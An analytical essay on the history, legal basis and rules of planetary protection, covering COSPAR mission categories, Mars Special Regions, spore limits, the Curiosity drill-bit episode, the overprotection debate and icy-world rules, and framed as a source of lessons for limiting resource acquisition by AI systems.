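# Declaring Whole Resource Classes Off Limits: Lessons from Planetary Protection for Governing AI

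## What planetary protection restricts and on what authority

Planetary protection is the practice of limiting biological contamination between Earth and other bodies in the Solar System. Spacecraft carry microbes and organic material from the rooms where engineers build them, and one that returns with dust or rock could, in principle, bring something living to Earth. Since the 1960s, space agencies have followed guidelines from an international scientific body, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), when cleaning hardware, choosing trajectories and planning sample containers.

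Scientists drew up the first guidelines before any spacecraft had touched another planet, and long before anyone had a strong commercial interest in reaching one. This timing makes planetary protection relevant to governance more generally. Can governments and scientific bodies put a whole class of resources off limits before powerful actors want it, and if so, what keeps it off limits once they do?

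The question now also applies to AI systems that could acquire assets on their own. A system able to trade, rent computing capacity and run a business without close supervision might end up controlling resources that nobody meant to give it. Limits on such acquisition may be easier to agree on while no company or government depends on it. There seems to be no detailed published comparison between planetary protection and AI resource limits, so any lessons have to come from reasoning about the cases. Those lessons depend largely on what kind of restriction planetary protection is.

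### Bans and conditions

A resource class is a kind of place, material or asset defined by a shared property rather than by a list of individual items. For example, in the current guidelines, COSPAR (2026) defines an Icy World as a nearly round body whose outermost layer is mostly water ice by volume. An appendix names 27 known or suspected members, from Europa to Pluto, but the rule also covers any body discovered later that fits the definition.

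A class ban forbids a particular use of every member of a resource class, no matter who the user is or how careful they are. Conditional access is weaker because it permits that use by anyone who meets stated conditions, such as a cleanliness limit.

Nearly all planetary protection rules set conditions on access rather than forbid it. COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection, which drafts the guidelines, says its objective is to enable safe scientific exploration, and COSPAR adds "not prohibit it". The policy does not put any body in the Solar System off limits. Even astronauts may go to Mars, although they cannot be sterilized. COSPAR accepts that a crew cannot do all its work inside closed systems, and asks for continued monitoring of microbes, a quarantine capability and robotic scouting of unknown sites. The rule closest to a flat prohibition is that a spacecraft on a high-risk sample mission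 should not return to the Earth or the Moon if its sealed container seems to have failed and sterilization is impossible. Even this rule is conditional, and a careful operator can expect to meet the condition for return.

A sufficiently demanding condition can still work like a ban, leaving a place unvisited even though the rules allow missions there. The best example is the Martian Special Region, an area where Earth organisms are likely to replicate or which might well support Martian life. These are the obvious places to look for life. Yet *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late* points out that no lander since the two Viking craft of 1976 had carried true life-detection instruments, and that the European ExoMars rover, designed with such instruments, did not have Special Regions among its objectives. The paper blames planetary protection policy for this paradox, but it argues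 for changing the rules, and mission planners may have had other reasons to avoid difficult terrain.

It is harder to establish how much of the deterrent is financial. *לקראת משימות מאוישות* (בליזובסקי, 2026), an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that the European Space Agency has estimated protection measures at up to about 5% of the mission cost for its ExoMars rover, now named Rosalind Franklin, and less than 1% for the Trace Gas Orbiter. The estimate includes staff, investment, design and operating measures, and consumables. These costs are modest for space missions, which counts against the common complaint that planetary protection is ruinously expensive. However, they do not show how much it would cost to land in a Special Region, where the entire landed system must meet a cleanliness standard that a life-detection mission elsewhere on Mars may apply only to its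 sampling hardware.

### What the rules protect

Forward contamination means carrying Earth organisms or organic material to another body, and back contamination means carrying possibly harmful extraterrestrial material to Earth. NASA's definition, which *Utilizing Martian samples for future planetary exploration* reproduces, treats the Earth and the Moon together as needing protection from returning samples. COSPAR does the same because, if Martian material could contaminate the Moon, every later trip between the Moon and the Earth would need its own controls.

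The two directions correspond to two aims. The first is to protect the search for life and for the chemistry that precedes it. If a microbe from a Florida cleanroom turns up in a Martian sample, the result is a false positive, because the mission brought the microbe with it. COSPAR notes that a false positive could also keep the sample locked in containment and lead to needlessly strict guidelines for every later mission. The second aim is to protect the Earth's biosphere, which COSPAR ranks above everything else in Mars exploration.

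COSPAR regards the chance that Earth microbes will multiply on another body as extremely low, since most surfaces appear hostile to all known life. The case for controls is that some pockets might be exceptions and that nobody can reverse contamination once it happens.

Neither aim protects other worlds for their own sake, which matters for the comparison with other resource rules. The Panel states that the policy does not protect celestial bodies as such, their environments or heritage sites. *Space Research Ethics* therefore warns against treating COSPAR as a general ethical authority, since its evaluations depend mainly on the value of astrobiology research. *Toward "Safe" Chemicals and Materials on Mars* identifies a related gap in the guidelines, which deal with microbial contamination, while landers also leave behind debris and synthetic chemicals that nobody restricts in the same way.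 Apart from the Earth, planetary protection conserves evidence, so a barren asteroid, which holds little of it, gets little protection. The rules do not govern who may own or mine what they find there.

### From Sputnik to the 1964 resolution

Within a year of the Soviet Union launching the first satellite in 1957, the International Council of Scientific Unions, an umbrella body for the world's scientific organisations, had set up a Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, this committee recommended a code of conduct for space missions, and the Council founded COSPAR when it accepted the recommendations. *Briefing on recent activities by the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (Coustenis, Hedman and Doran, 2024) places the founding at a meeting in London in 1958.

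In 1961 the Council called on every country whose launches might harm other research to supply the information needed to judge the risk. A COSPAR consultative group then produced the quarantine requirements that COSPAR published as a resolution in 1964 (Sterns and Tennen, 2002). The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) dates NASA's own policies for the Moon, Mars and Venus to 1963, a year before the resolution.

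Resolution 26, which COSPAR issued at its assembly in Florence, set two probability limits, which the National Academies' *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) reports. For any spacecraft meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere, the chance of a single viable organism aboard had to be below 1 in 10,000. For an unsterilized spacecraft meant to fly past or orbit, the chance of an accidental impact could be no more than 3 in 100,000.

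Accounts differ on where the 1 in 10,000 figure came from. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman attributes it to the limits of the dry-heat sterilization technology of the day, in a directive reproduced in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026). Scientists in the early 1960s also calculated the same figure from the risk they were prepared to accept over roughly a decade of landings. The two accounts are compatible, but the figure is easier to discard if it reflects old sterilization technology than if it reflects a judgement about risk.

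### Five categories

COSPAR once applied one standard to every planet, but it now sorts missions into five categories according to the target body and what the spacecraft will do there. The requirements generally rise with the contamination risk. Category V is a special case because it adds requirements for the return leg to those of whichever category applied on the way out.

| Category | Example | Main duties under the 2026 policy |
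|---|---|---|
| I | Any one-way mission to Io, a volcanic moon of Jupiter | No biological controls; at most basic documentation and care over where spent launch hardware goes |
| II | Any one-way mission to Venus | A short planetary protection plan, with reports before and after launch, after the encounter and at the end of the mission |
| III | Mars orbiter | Fuller documentation, cleanroom assembly, and a limit on the chance of hitting Mars or else the cleanliness of a lander |
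| IV | Mars lander | Measurement and active reduction of bioburden, an analysis of contamination probability, an inventory of organic materials, and sterilization of some hardware where necessary |
| V | Mars sample return ("restricted Earth return") | Outbound duties as above; no destructive impact on return; containment of unsterilized samples and hardware until tests or sterilization make release safe |

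Bioburden is the number of living microorganisms on or in a spacecraft. COSPAR sets numerical limits on it for Mars landers, using heat-resistant spores as the measure. An orbiter can avoid those limits if the chance that any part of it hits Mars is no more than 1% in the first 20 years after launch and no more than 5% between year 20 and year 50.

The table shows that a class rule can make fine distinctions. Mars appears in three rows because flying over it, landing on it and bringing part of it back to Earth pose different risks. Category V also has a lenient version, "unrestricted Earth return", for bodies that scientists agree are lifeless. For example, a mission bringing back a sample from Venus has no planetary protection duties on its return trip.

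COSPAR's 2026 policy places the burden of proof for Icy Worlds on the mission, so the default protects bodies that no spacecraft has yet studied closely. Orbiters start in Category III and landers in Category IV. A team that wants the lighter Category II must show by calculation that its spacecraft is very unlikely to reach any environment warm enough for Earth life.

### How long the protection lasts

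These restrictions are designed to be temporary. They apply during the period of biological exploration, when a body is to stay uncontaminated so that scientists can search it for life. COSPAR sets this period at 50 years from the spacecraft's launch for Mars and at 1,000 years from the beginning of the 21st century for Icy Worlds. The period for Icy Worlds is longer because missions to the outer Solar System are rarer than missions to Mars, so COSPAR expects a thorough search to take far longer there.

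The period entered the rules in 1967, when COSPAR replaced its interim framework with limits on the probability that a planet would be contaminated during that time. A probability limit needs a fixed period because small risks add up. If each mission has a chance *p* of contaminating a planet, the chance that at least one of *N* missions does so is at most *N* × *p*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, ten missions could reach 1 in 1,000. COSPAR still recommends that ceiling for a whole body over the whole period wherever it gives no more specific number. Without an end date, the number of missions has no bound, so no fixed allowance per mission above zero would be safe.

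COSPAR counts the years differently for Icy Worlds and Mars. The window for Icy Worlds has a fixed end, at about the year 3000. The Martian window restarts with each launch, so the protected period for a lander launched in 2030 runs until 2080, and the end date keeps moving later as long as missions continue. Isaacman's directive instead describes NASA as operating at the close of the original 50-year period, but there is no such close under COSPAR's definition. The Panel kept the 50 years in a Mars update that it endorsed on 29 September 2026. Cowing (2026) reported the next day, in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*, that the update still needed final approval.

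A time limit makes a restriction easier to accept, since nobody has to give anything up permanently. It also gives those who want access an end date to dispute.

### From treaty to contract

The legal basis for planetary protection is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has 118 parties. Article IX requires them to explore celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", to avoid adverse changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, and to adopt "appropriate measures" for this purpose where necessary. A state that expects its activity to interfere harmfully with other states' peaceful exploration must consult them first. These duties are binding, and according to the National Academies' 2017 report, ratification made them part of domestic law in the United States. But the treaty does not define "harmful" or "contamination", and it leaves each government to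 judge which measures are appropriate.

Article VI extends the duties to private actors through their governments. Companies are not parties to the treaty, but states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, including those of companies and other non-governmental bodies. These private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

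COSPAR's policy specifies measures that Article IX leaves undefined, but it does not have the treaty's legal force. The Panel describes itself as the only international mechanism set up in response to the Article's call for appropriate measures. Its members come in roughly equal numbers from space authorities and from independent science, and the chair and vice-chairs cannot represent an authority responsible for treaty compliance. The Panel reviews published research, consults outside experts and proposes changes, which take effect only after COSPAR's Bureau validates them and do not need ratification by any parliament. Approval can be quick. Panel members endorsed the present text on 6 October 2025 and the Bureau approved it on 7 November, although the discussion of Icy Worlds behind it had taken years.

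COSPAR has recently become more explicit about the limits of its authority. The editorial to an earlier revision, COSPAR (2024), explains that the policy now refers to Article VI as well as Article IX to cover states' responsibility for non-governmental missions. The same revision began describing the policy as an "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard", so that nobody could present it as a mandatory route to compliance with Article IX. COSPAR asks operators to share their protection plans before launch and to report afterwards, but it cannot inspect a spacecraft or penalise anyone.

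The planetary protection policy is advisory, but space agencies can make it binding on their project managers. Moro-Aguilar and Tennen note in *Planetary Protection* that NASA and the European Space Agency have built the policy into their governing regulations. The responsible national or international authority certifies that a mission complies, while engineers choose how to comply. NASA can also write the requirements into contracts when it pays for a private flight.

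### Why a voluntary text held

For several decades the arrangement worked because the people who wrote the guidelines were close to those who had to follow them. A handful of space agencies sent experts to COSPAR, paid for nearly all missions beyond Earth orbit, and flew those missions largely for science. Contamination would have damaged the science they were paying for. An agency looking for life on Mars has good reason to clean its own instruments, whatever the law requires. It also has reason to want other agencies to do the same, and because there were so few agencies, each could expect to depend on the others' data and goodwill for a long time.

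*Planetary Protection Challenges from the Human Exploration of Mars* (2018) offers a similar explanation, that scientific, political and economic conditions converged for decades in favour of effective protection. It is a chapter of the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development*, which gives several reasons to doubt that these conditions will converge again: sample return and human missions to Mars, missions to the ocean worlds of the outer Solar System, and cost caps on ever more complex spacecraft.

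Many space lawyers and scientists nonetheless regard the policy as a success of expert governance, because knowledge about where life can survive changes every few years and a scientific panel can revise its numbers to match. A treaty that fixed spore counts in 1967 would have been obsolete by the time Viking landed, and amending it would have required agreement among governments that had many other disputes. A voluntary text may also attract wider support than a binding one, since states give up less by accepting it. *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy* (Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues, 2026) calls the guidelines "globally supported". This is the Panel's leadership describing its own work, but the adoption of the policy by major agencies supports the claim.

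The objection to COSPAR's guidelines is that they are not legally binding. They persuade people who already care about astrobiology, but not an operator who believes Mars is lifeless or wants to build there. Defenders reply that Article VI solves this problem, because a government must authorize and supervise private missions and will look to COSPAR for its standard. A government may do so, but the treaty doesn't require it to, and Moro-Aguilar and Tennen count states' failure to apply the policy to private missions in their regulations among the policy's significant gaps.

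The long record of compliance does little to decide between these views, because it comes almost entirely from agencies that had their own reasons to comply. It shows that a voluntary rule can coordinate willing parties over a long period. For most of the policy's history, no party that wanted what the rule puts off limits had the means to reach Mars, so the rule's ability to restrain such a party is largely untested.

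## The parts of Mars where Earth microbes might grow

Planetary protection rules are most detailed for Mars, and the strictest of these apply to its Special Regions. An ordinary Mars lander may carry several hundred thousand bacterial spores, but one that lands in a Special Region may have only 30 on its surfaces. These limits differ so much that the boundary of the category matters as much as the limits themselves, and scientists have argued over where to draw it since COSPAR created the category in the early 2000s.

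### Water and warmth together

COSPAR has not yet identified any Special Region on the basis of possible Martian life, because it lacks the information to do so. In practice, Special Regions are therefore defined by what Earth microbes need, which COSPAR reduces to enough water and warmth.

The measure for water is water activity, which is the vapour pressure of the water in a material divided by that of pure water at the same temperature. Pure water has a value of 1, and strong brines have much lower values. COSPAR's lower limits for growth are a water activity of 0.5 and a temperature of −28°C, and a site must meet both at the same time. Liquid water alone is not enough, as COSPAR points out, because some brines on Earth stay liquid below −40°C but have too low a water activity to be habitable. Martian ground may take up moisture at night, when it is coldest, and lose it by day, so it may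 be wet enough and warm enough only at different times. Under an earlier version of the policy, COSPAR (2021), mission teams had to assess how far apart in time the two conditions occur.

Both limits include a margin. According to the National Academies' *Mars Special Regions*, in 2014 the Mars Exploration Program Analysis Group (MEPAG), a forum of scientists that advises NASA, put the limits of Earth life at −18°C and a water activity of 0.60. COSPAR's limits are ten degrees colder and 0.1 lower in water activity. The coldest growth that *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late* cites is that of a permafrost bacterium whose population doubled in about 40 days at −15°C in a rich laboratory medium.

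The class of Special Regions could have been far larger. In 2006 a National Academies committee concluded that nobody had enough data to distinguish Special Regions from the rest of Mars, and advised NASA to treat every landing site as one until better measurements existed. Every lander would then have needed the severe cleaning that NASA gave the Viking landers in the 1970s. Faced with this prospect, NASA asked MEPAG for a quantitative definition, and the group proposed thresholds of −20°C and a water activity of 0.5, margins included. Participants at a 2007 COSPAR meeting agreed that the data could support a distinction, but lowered the temperature to −25°C. So the boundary partly reflects what NASA was willing to pay for. The narrower definition also had a scientific advantage, because mission teams could test a site against it.

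### How COSPAR treats doubtful sites

Testing a site is difficult because most evidence about Martian terrain comes from orbit. According to the National Academies' *Review of the MEPAG Report on Mars Special Regions* (2015), written jointly with the European Science Foundation, scientists know little about Martian conditions at the scale of a microbe, where a damp pocket could exist in dry ground. The review also notes that they don't know whether one cell, ten or a million would be enough to start a population on another planet.

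The joint committee proposed calling doubtful terrain an "Uncertain Region" and treating it as a Special Region until someone proves otherwise. An organisation that wants to investigate such a place would have to use the latest evidence to show whether its landing site is a Special Region.

COSPAR's 2021 policy applied the same presumption to a list of features. It treated gullies, caves, anything more than 5 metres underground and recurring slope lineae as Special Regions "until demonstrated otherwise". Recurring slope lineae are dark streaks that lengthen down warm slopes, fade and return in later Martian years. Groundwater, sources of methane and geothermal activity would also count if anyone found them. Less suggestive features, including other dark streaks, needed case-by-case evaluation. The 2026 policy replaces the list with references to three scientific papers.

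A spacecraft can also create a Special Region. Some rovers run on heat from decaying plutonium, and if one crashed into icy ground, that heat could melt the ice and keep the water warm. COSPAR leaves such cases to be evaluated individually.

### The limits in 2026

| Mission | Limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary lander | An average of 300 spores per square metre, 300,000 on all surfaces, and 500,000 in total |
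| Lander that sets down in a Special Region | 30 spores on the surfaces of the whole landed system |
| Lander or rover that drives or drills into a Special Region | 30 surface spores for the whole landed system, or the same level for the parts that touch the region if the team can keep them from being recontaminated |
| Orbiter or flyby | A chance of hitting Mars of at most 1% in the first 20 years and 5% from year 20 to year 50, or else the limits for an ordinary lander |
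| Any part of the launch vehicle | A chance of hitting Mars of at most 1 in 10,000 over 50 years |

The spore total for an ordinary lander includes spores trapped in joints and sealed inside materials such as paint and glue. COSPAR counts internal surfaces as exposed if gas can reach them, so the exposed area can be much larger than the spacecraft's outer surface.

Suppose that area is 1,000 square metres. At the permitted average of 300 spores per square metre, the lander carries 300,000 surface spores, which is the whole surface allowance. It can carry another 200,000 in its joints and inside its materials. A lander with 2,000 square metres of surface would have to average no more than 150 spores per square metre to stay within the surface allowance. One with 500 square metres could carry only 150,000 surface spores, because it would reach the limit on the average before the limit on the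 total.

The limit of 30 spores for Special Regions comes from the same figure. COSPAR assumes that a team first cleans its spacecraft to the ordinary standard of 300,000 spores and then kills all but one in 10,000 of the surviving organisms, which leaves 30. The team calculates this final number from the contamination measured before the last treatment and the known killing power of the method, rather than counting the remaining spores.

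### How engineers count spores

To estimate bioburden, technicians swab or wipe the hardware and heat what they collect to 80°C for 15 minutes. They then spread the survivors on a standard nutrient jelly, keep it at 32°C for 72 hours and count what grows.

The heating step kills most active cells and leaves hardy ones, mainly bacterial spores. NASA chose spores as its indicator early in the Viking programme because they withstand harsh conditions, including dry heat. If a treatment kills the spores, it has probably killed more delicate organisms too.

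The method misses microbes that die at 80°C, need more than three days to grow, cannot feed on this jelly or cannot tolerate oxygen. Yet a microbe adapted to cold ground with little oxygen might do better on Mars than one that thrives in a warm dish. The count is therefore best read as a measure of cleanliness for comparing missions. It can also overstate the danger. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021) notes that the rules do not account for microbes that ultraviolet light and dryness kill after landing. The rules also do not make clear whether a rover could meet the limit by cleaning its drill bit on Mars.

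Viking set the standard for later landers. After cleaning the two Viking landers, engineers baked each one in dry heat at more than 110°C for over a day. COSPAR's 2021 policy described the requirements for later landers as generally similar to Viking's, except for the sterilization of the complete lander. In effect, an ordinary lander today has to be about as clean as Viking was before baking, and a lander in a Special Region has to be about as clean as Viking was afterwards. Although the baking is called sterilization, it greatly reduces the number of living organisms without guaranteeing that none survive.

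### Curiosity and its drill bits

The team behind NASA's Curiosity rover departed from an agreed procedure. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that planners first proposed the mission in 2004 under a category that would have let the rover explore a region with ice and water, provided that engineers sterilized the parts that would touch the Martian surface. The engineers planned to pack three drill bits in a sterile box, which the rover would open only after landing. Its arm would then take out the bits one at a time.

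Some months before Curiosity's launch in November 2011, the project team opened the box and fitted a bit to the drill. They worked in a standard cleanroom, and the equipment did not go through the last ultra-clean step in the protection plan. Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, said in Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup* that the decision reached her "very late in the game". The team did not ask for permission to deviate from the plan until a few months before launch.

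On 1 November, less than four weeks before launch, Conley had the mission moved to the category for ordinary landers, which excludes Special Regions. In Science Friday's *Mars Rover May Be Contaminated with Earth Microbes* (2012), she confirmed that her office had heard late but said the mission was fully compliant. According to an August 2012 NASA fact sheet, Curiosity complied mainly through cleanroom protocols and periodic cleaning, which is how an ordinary lander meets its limits. The details about the bits come largely from Conley, who had reason to be annoyed, but another NASA official confirmed that someone had unsealed the box and said the room was nearly sterile.

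Because the rover was less clean than planned, the condition kept it out of the places that required extra cleanliness, without any court or fine. But the engineers changed the hardware first, and the protection officer then changed the category to match. That was easy to accept in 2011, when nobody expected the rover to encounter water at its landing site in Gale Crater.

The limits on where Curiosity could go mattered more once scientists noticed dark streaks on slopes in Gale Crater, which the rover was exploring. In 2015 researchers reported signs of hydrated salts in similar streaks elsewhere on Mars, which suggested that salty water might be flowing there. Curiosity was within reach of a possible Special Region, an area where Earth microbes might grow, but was not clean enough to enter it.

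*Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late*, which Alberto Fairén and three other astrobiologists published in 2017, says that Curiosity had recently been "forbidden" to sample the streaks, but it cites only a 2016 *Nature* news report about a possible restriction, headlined "Mars contamination fear could divert Curiosity rover". The four scientists complained that NASA would need another multibillion-dollar mission to do what Curiosity could already do, which included at least checking the streaks for brine. Conley and John Rummel, her predecessor at NASA, suggested that the rover's operators would have other reasons to stay away, such as the risk of a mission-ending accident. *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* (Fairén, Parro and colleagues, 2018) answered that the drive would be no harder than crossing a sand dune.

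### The case that Mars is overprotected

The dispute over the streaks was part of a longer one. In *The overprotection of Mars*, Fairén and Schulze-Makuch (2013) argued that costly sterilization was holding back the search for living organisms and should be re-evaluated. Conley replied in the same journal with Rummel, who by then chaired COSPAR's Panel, and the two sides debated again in 2017.

The main argument against cleaning spacecraft bound for Mars is that Earth life has very probably reached the planet already. Meteorite impacts have been throwing rocks from Earth to Mars for about four billion years, and incompletely sterilized spacecraft have been landing or crashing there for decades. On this argument, cleaning is too late if Earth life can survive on Mars, because it has already settled there, and pointless if it can't.

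The spacecraft half of this claim is secure, since even a well-cleaned lander carries living spores. The meteorite half is an inference, and both sides cite an estimate that rocks travel from Earth to Mars about ten times less often than from Mars to Earth. The logic also has a gap, because arriving on Mars is different from arriving at one of the few spots where growth is possible, and a drill can carry modern microbes straight into such a spot. *Setting the Stage*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2021 study of the spore limits, similarly treats the mere transfer of organisms as a minor concern and focuses on organisms that proliferate, for example in a cave system linked to others underground, and then confuse the search for native life.

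Fairén and his co-authors also argue that radiation, cold, dryness and reactive chemicals on the surface kill whatever lands there. They cite an expedition across the Arctic whose vehicles left little or no contamination on the surrounding snow, and soils in the high Antarctic valleys where life barely functions even though the wind keeps bringing in new microbes. Conley and Rummel respond that biologists keep finding life in harsher places on Earth, and planetary scientists keep finding conditions on Mars that look more like those in inhabited places. Both sides can be right. The evidence for a deadly surface is good, and it supports lenient limits for ordinary landers, which already have them. It is much weaker evidence about Special Regions, because these are by definition the places where the general rule might fail.

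They also claim that cleaning spacecraft is self-defeating, because heat and peroxide kill the weak microbes and spare the tough ones, which are the only ones with a chance on Mars. Schulze-Makuch listed a version of this among the 2013 arguments in Smithsonian magazine's *It's Time to Loosen Planetary Protection Rules for Mars*. The 2017 paper presents this only as a possible finding of future research, which is about as much as the evidence supports. COSPAR says that its 30-spore limit already takes hardy organisms into account, and a treatment that favours tough microbes can still leave far fewer of them.

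Fairén and his colleagues think scientists could recognise a Martian microbe if they found one. Researchers could read its genetic sequence, place it on the tree of life, and compare it with the microbes catalogued in spacecraft cleanrooms. A close match would indicate that it came from Earth. They also estimate that 100 active cells, doubling every 2.5 years, would after 50 years reach about 5,000 cells per gram in a square kilometre, roughly the detection threshold of many instruments. This estimate is wrong, because twenty doublings turn 100 cells into about 105 million, enough to reach that density in only about 21 kilograms of soil. Spread over a square kilometre, the cells would be far too sparse for such instruments to detect.

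The claim that scientists could tell Martian life from Earth contamination is the weakest part of the case against the rules. Conley and Rummel object that Martian life may not use DNA or RNA, in which case there would be no sequence to compare. They also point to Curiosity's chemistry laboratory, which has detected contamination from Earth at levels that swamp possible Martian signals, according to the space journalist Leonard David. The National Academies sided with them in 2021, finding no broad consensus on any reliable way to tell Martian life from Earth life. Schulze-Makuch still disagreed, but conceded in Smithsonian magazine that contamination would make Martian life harder to identify and that missions should avoid it.

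The critics are most persuasive on cost. In an interview for *The overprotection of Mars?* (2013), Fairén said that Viking had spent over 10% of its billion-dollar budget on planetary protection. He told Scientific American's *Is NASA Too Worried about Contaminating Mars?* that protection could easily double the cost of a mission to look for life. Conley and Rummel answered that the expense is excessive only "if the objectives aren't worth the cost", and Rummel added that engineers have known how to do the work since Viking. He wanted NASA to make it cheaper and routine, not "done by exception", as on Curiosity. But modern electronics may not tolerate the heat used to sterilize Viking, and Fairén and colleagues quote a study of sample return in which most spacecraft designers expected heat sterilization to be extraordinarily expensive. Fairén also allowed that if contamination were a real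 risk, agencies would have to sterilize whatever the cost. His argument from cost therefore depends on the dilemma, which is too weak to support it.

In 2013 the two critics still accepted some sterilization for missions that look for life, to avoid false positives. Rummel replied that their proposed reforms were almost the same as the existing rules. By 2017 Fairén and his new co-authors had gone further and called for immediate access to Special Regions for rovers as clean as Curiosity. They argued that astronauts will bring microbes that nobody can remove, so robots should search the best sites first. Conley and Rummel asked why robots should be allowed to contaminate Mars before people arrive, and insisted that there was still time to explore it properly. Fairén and colleagues denied wanting any contamination and said that robots barely contaminate Mars at all.

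The defenders themselves raised the most awkward point for their case when they wrote that no confirmed Special Region exists and that present missions can't reach the best candidates, such as deep aquifers. Fairén and colleagues asked what the policy was protecting in that case. A precautionary class can be reasonable before it has any confirmed members, since its purpose is to prevent an irreversible mistake. But it needs a way to remove doubtful members, which is difficult when the rule keeps out the instruments that could show whether they belong.

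### What the streaks turned out to be

Late in 2017, Colin Dundas and colleagues reported from orbital observations that the streaks end on slopes with the same angle at which dry, loose sand stops flowing on active Martian dunes. The National Academies concluded in 2018 that the streaks "may have a lot more to do with flowing sand than with running water".

This finding took away the critics' best example. If the streaks are dry, Curiosity missed no chance to sample a Martian brine, although a visit might have settled the question sooner. The result also showed that researchers can sometimes investigate a protected site without entering it. But the precaution had probably protected a sand flow, so the result didn't vindicate its defenders either. Fairén and colleagues, writing soon afterwards, treated the question as open and cited work on both sides. They added that their argument would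 apply to any other rover if the signs of water in Gale Crater proved inconclusive.

COSPAR's 2021 policy, approved more than three years after the finding, still listed confirmed and partially confirmed streaks among the features to treat as Special Regions. The 2026 policy replaces that list with citations to three papers from 2006, 2010 and 2014, all before Dundas's result. A mission team that wanted to drive up to a streak could cite the sand evidence, but it would still have to prove its case.

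## Icy moons, and spacecraft destroyed to protect them

Earth microbes growing in a damp pocket on Mars would probably stay near it. But several moons of Jupiter and Saturn appear to have oceans beneath their ice, and Rettberg, Antunes and colleagues (2019) warn in *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest* that contamination of such an ocean could become global. NASA has destroyed two orbiters to keep them from hitting one of these moons.

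### Galileo, Cassini and Juno

The Galileo spacecraft began orbiting Jupiter in 1995 and found evidence of an ocean under the surface of Europa. By 2000 NASA was planning how to end the mission. Once the propellant ran out, controllers would not be able to point the antenna at the Earth or change course, and the spacecraft might eventually hit Europa. John Rummel, then NASA's planetary protection officer, asked a committee of the National Academies' Space Studies Board (2000) to assess the options. The committee agreed with NASA, which preferred a collision with Jupiter for operational reasons (SpaceRef, *On Scientific Assessment of Options for the Disposal of the Galileo Spacecraft*). An alternative involving the moons Io and Amalthea did not fit the project's budget.

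According to *Project Galileo*, a last gravity assist in January 2002 put the spacecraft on course for Jupiter, and it broke up in the planet's atmosphere on 21 September 2003. NASA gave up little by destroying it. The agency had already extended the mission three times, and it said the propellant was nearly gone.

Cassini reached Saturn in 2004 and found a global ocean inside the moon Enceladus. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Scientists Engineered Cassini's Final Demise* describes how the team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory chose how to end the mission. Engineers ruled out a crash into the rings because they could not show that every fragment would miss Enceladus and Titan, another moon they wanted to protect. They rejected a trip to another planet because they still had questions about Saturn. A permanent orbit was unsafe because Titan's gravity could one day send the spacecraft into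 a habitable moon. The team used Titan's gravity to steer Cassini through 22 passes between Saturn and its rings, a region no mission had explored, and then into the planet in September 2017.

Galileo and Cassini had each found the ocean that made their disposal necessary. Cassini's loss was more serious than Galileo's because it left no spacecraft at Saturn. The Space Review noted at the time that no return mission was planned, although NASA has since chosen Dragonfly, a mission to Titan. But both spacecraft were near the end of their working lives, and their last passes produced new science. Their disposal is therefore good evidence that NASA will plan ahead to avoid contamination, but weak evidence that it would end a mission with years of useful work left.

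Juno, which has orbited Jupiter since 2016, also posed a risk to Europa. In January 2026, Benardini, Lalime and colleagues told COSPAR's Panel in *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* that the mission's planned operations could no longer lead to an accidental impact there. This is a firmer assurance than Juno's original one, which depended partly on simulations of whether microbes would survive the crash.

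### From two moons to a whole class

COSPAR's rules used to single out Europa and Enceladus for strict treatment. *Planetary Protection of Icy Worlds* (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) listed 26 bodies that a broader class would cover. Nineteen of them, including Jupiter's moon Callisto, were in the light Category II without any special calculation. Another five, including Ganymede, Titan and Pluto, belonged there only if a team could show that the mission's chance of contaminating water below the surface was under 1 in 10,000.

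The 2026 policy reverses the presumption for all 24 and adds the dwarf planet Ceres. COSPAR explains that newer analyses point to possible concerns beyond Europa and Enceladus, even where an ocean is deeper, as on Ganymede and Titan, or ancient, as on Ceres. It also wanted to drop the special process for the five bodies, which mission planners often found unclear.

To qualify for Category II, a team must now show a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of its spacecraft will reach an environment warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. The calculation must account for accidental impacts on other bodies of interest in the same system and for the time material would take to sink or move into warmer ice, and it must assume the worst-case angle and speed for a crash. Heat from the crash counts only if it opens a connection to deeper layers that are already warm.

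The spacecraft's cleanliness does not affect the result of this test. A mission that fails it stays in Category III or IV, and its team must show by a second calculation that the chance of a living organism reaching such an environment is below 1 in 10,000. Cleaning helps at this stage, because fewer microbes at launch mean fewer survivors. Doran and other members of the Panel set out the two stages in *Proposed updates to the COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to icy worlds* (2026).

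The old rules were based on the presence of liquid water, and the Panel members had two reasons for switching to temperature. Liquid water does not always make a place habitable, as the coldest brines show. Microbes on Earth also live in relatively warm ice, so a moon could be habitable without an ocean. As Doran and colleagues point out, ice at −28°C has a water activity well above the minimum for growth, which leaves temperature as the limiting condition. Temperature alone would not be a sufficient test on Mars, where dryness is often the limit.

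The new trigger makes the rules stricter in some places and more lenient in others. Doran and colleagues put the ammonia-rich water inside Titan at about −100°C, which is liquid but far too cold to count under the 2026 policy. In an example model they show for Enceladus, the ice shell is 5 kilometres thick and reaches −28°C at a depth of 4 kilometres, so the environment of concern would begin a kilometre above the ocean.

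Ceres was a harder case because scientists disagree about how icy it is. In 2024 Doran and colleagues said it was unclear whether Ceres qualified and proposed handling it separately. A presentation to the National Academies suggested another option, lowering the required share of ice from half to 20% so that Ceres would qualify. COSPAR kept the threshold at half but still included Ceres, citing a general consensus that its outer layer is more than half ice, and evidence of liquid at depth and possibly continuing activity. COSPAR calls this a conservative choice because some of the ground near the surface may not be mostly ice and may have too little available water for organisms to grow.

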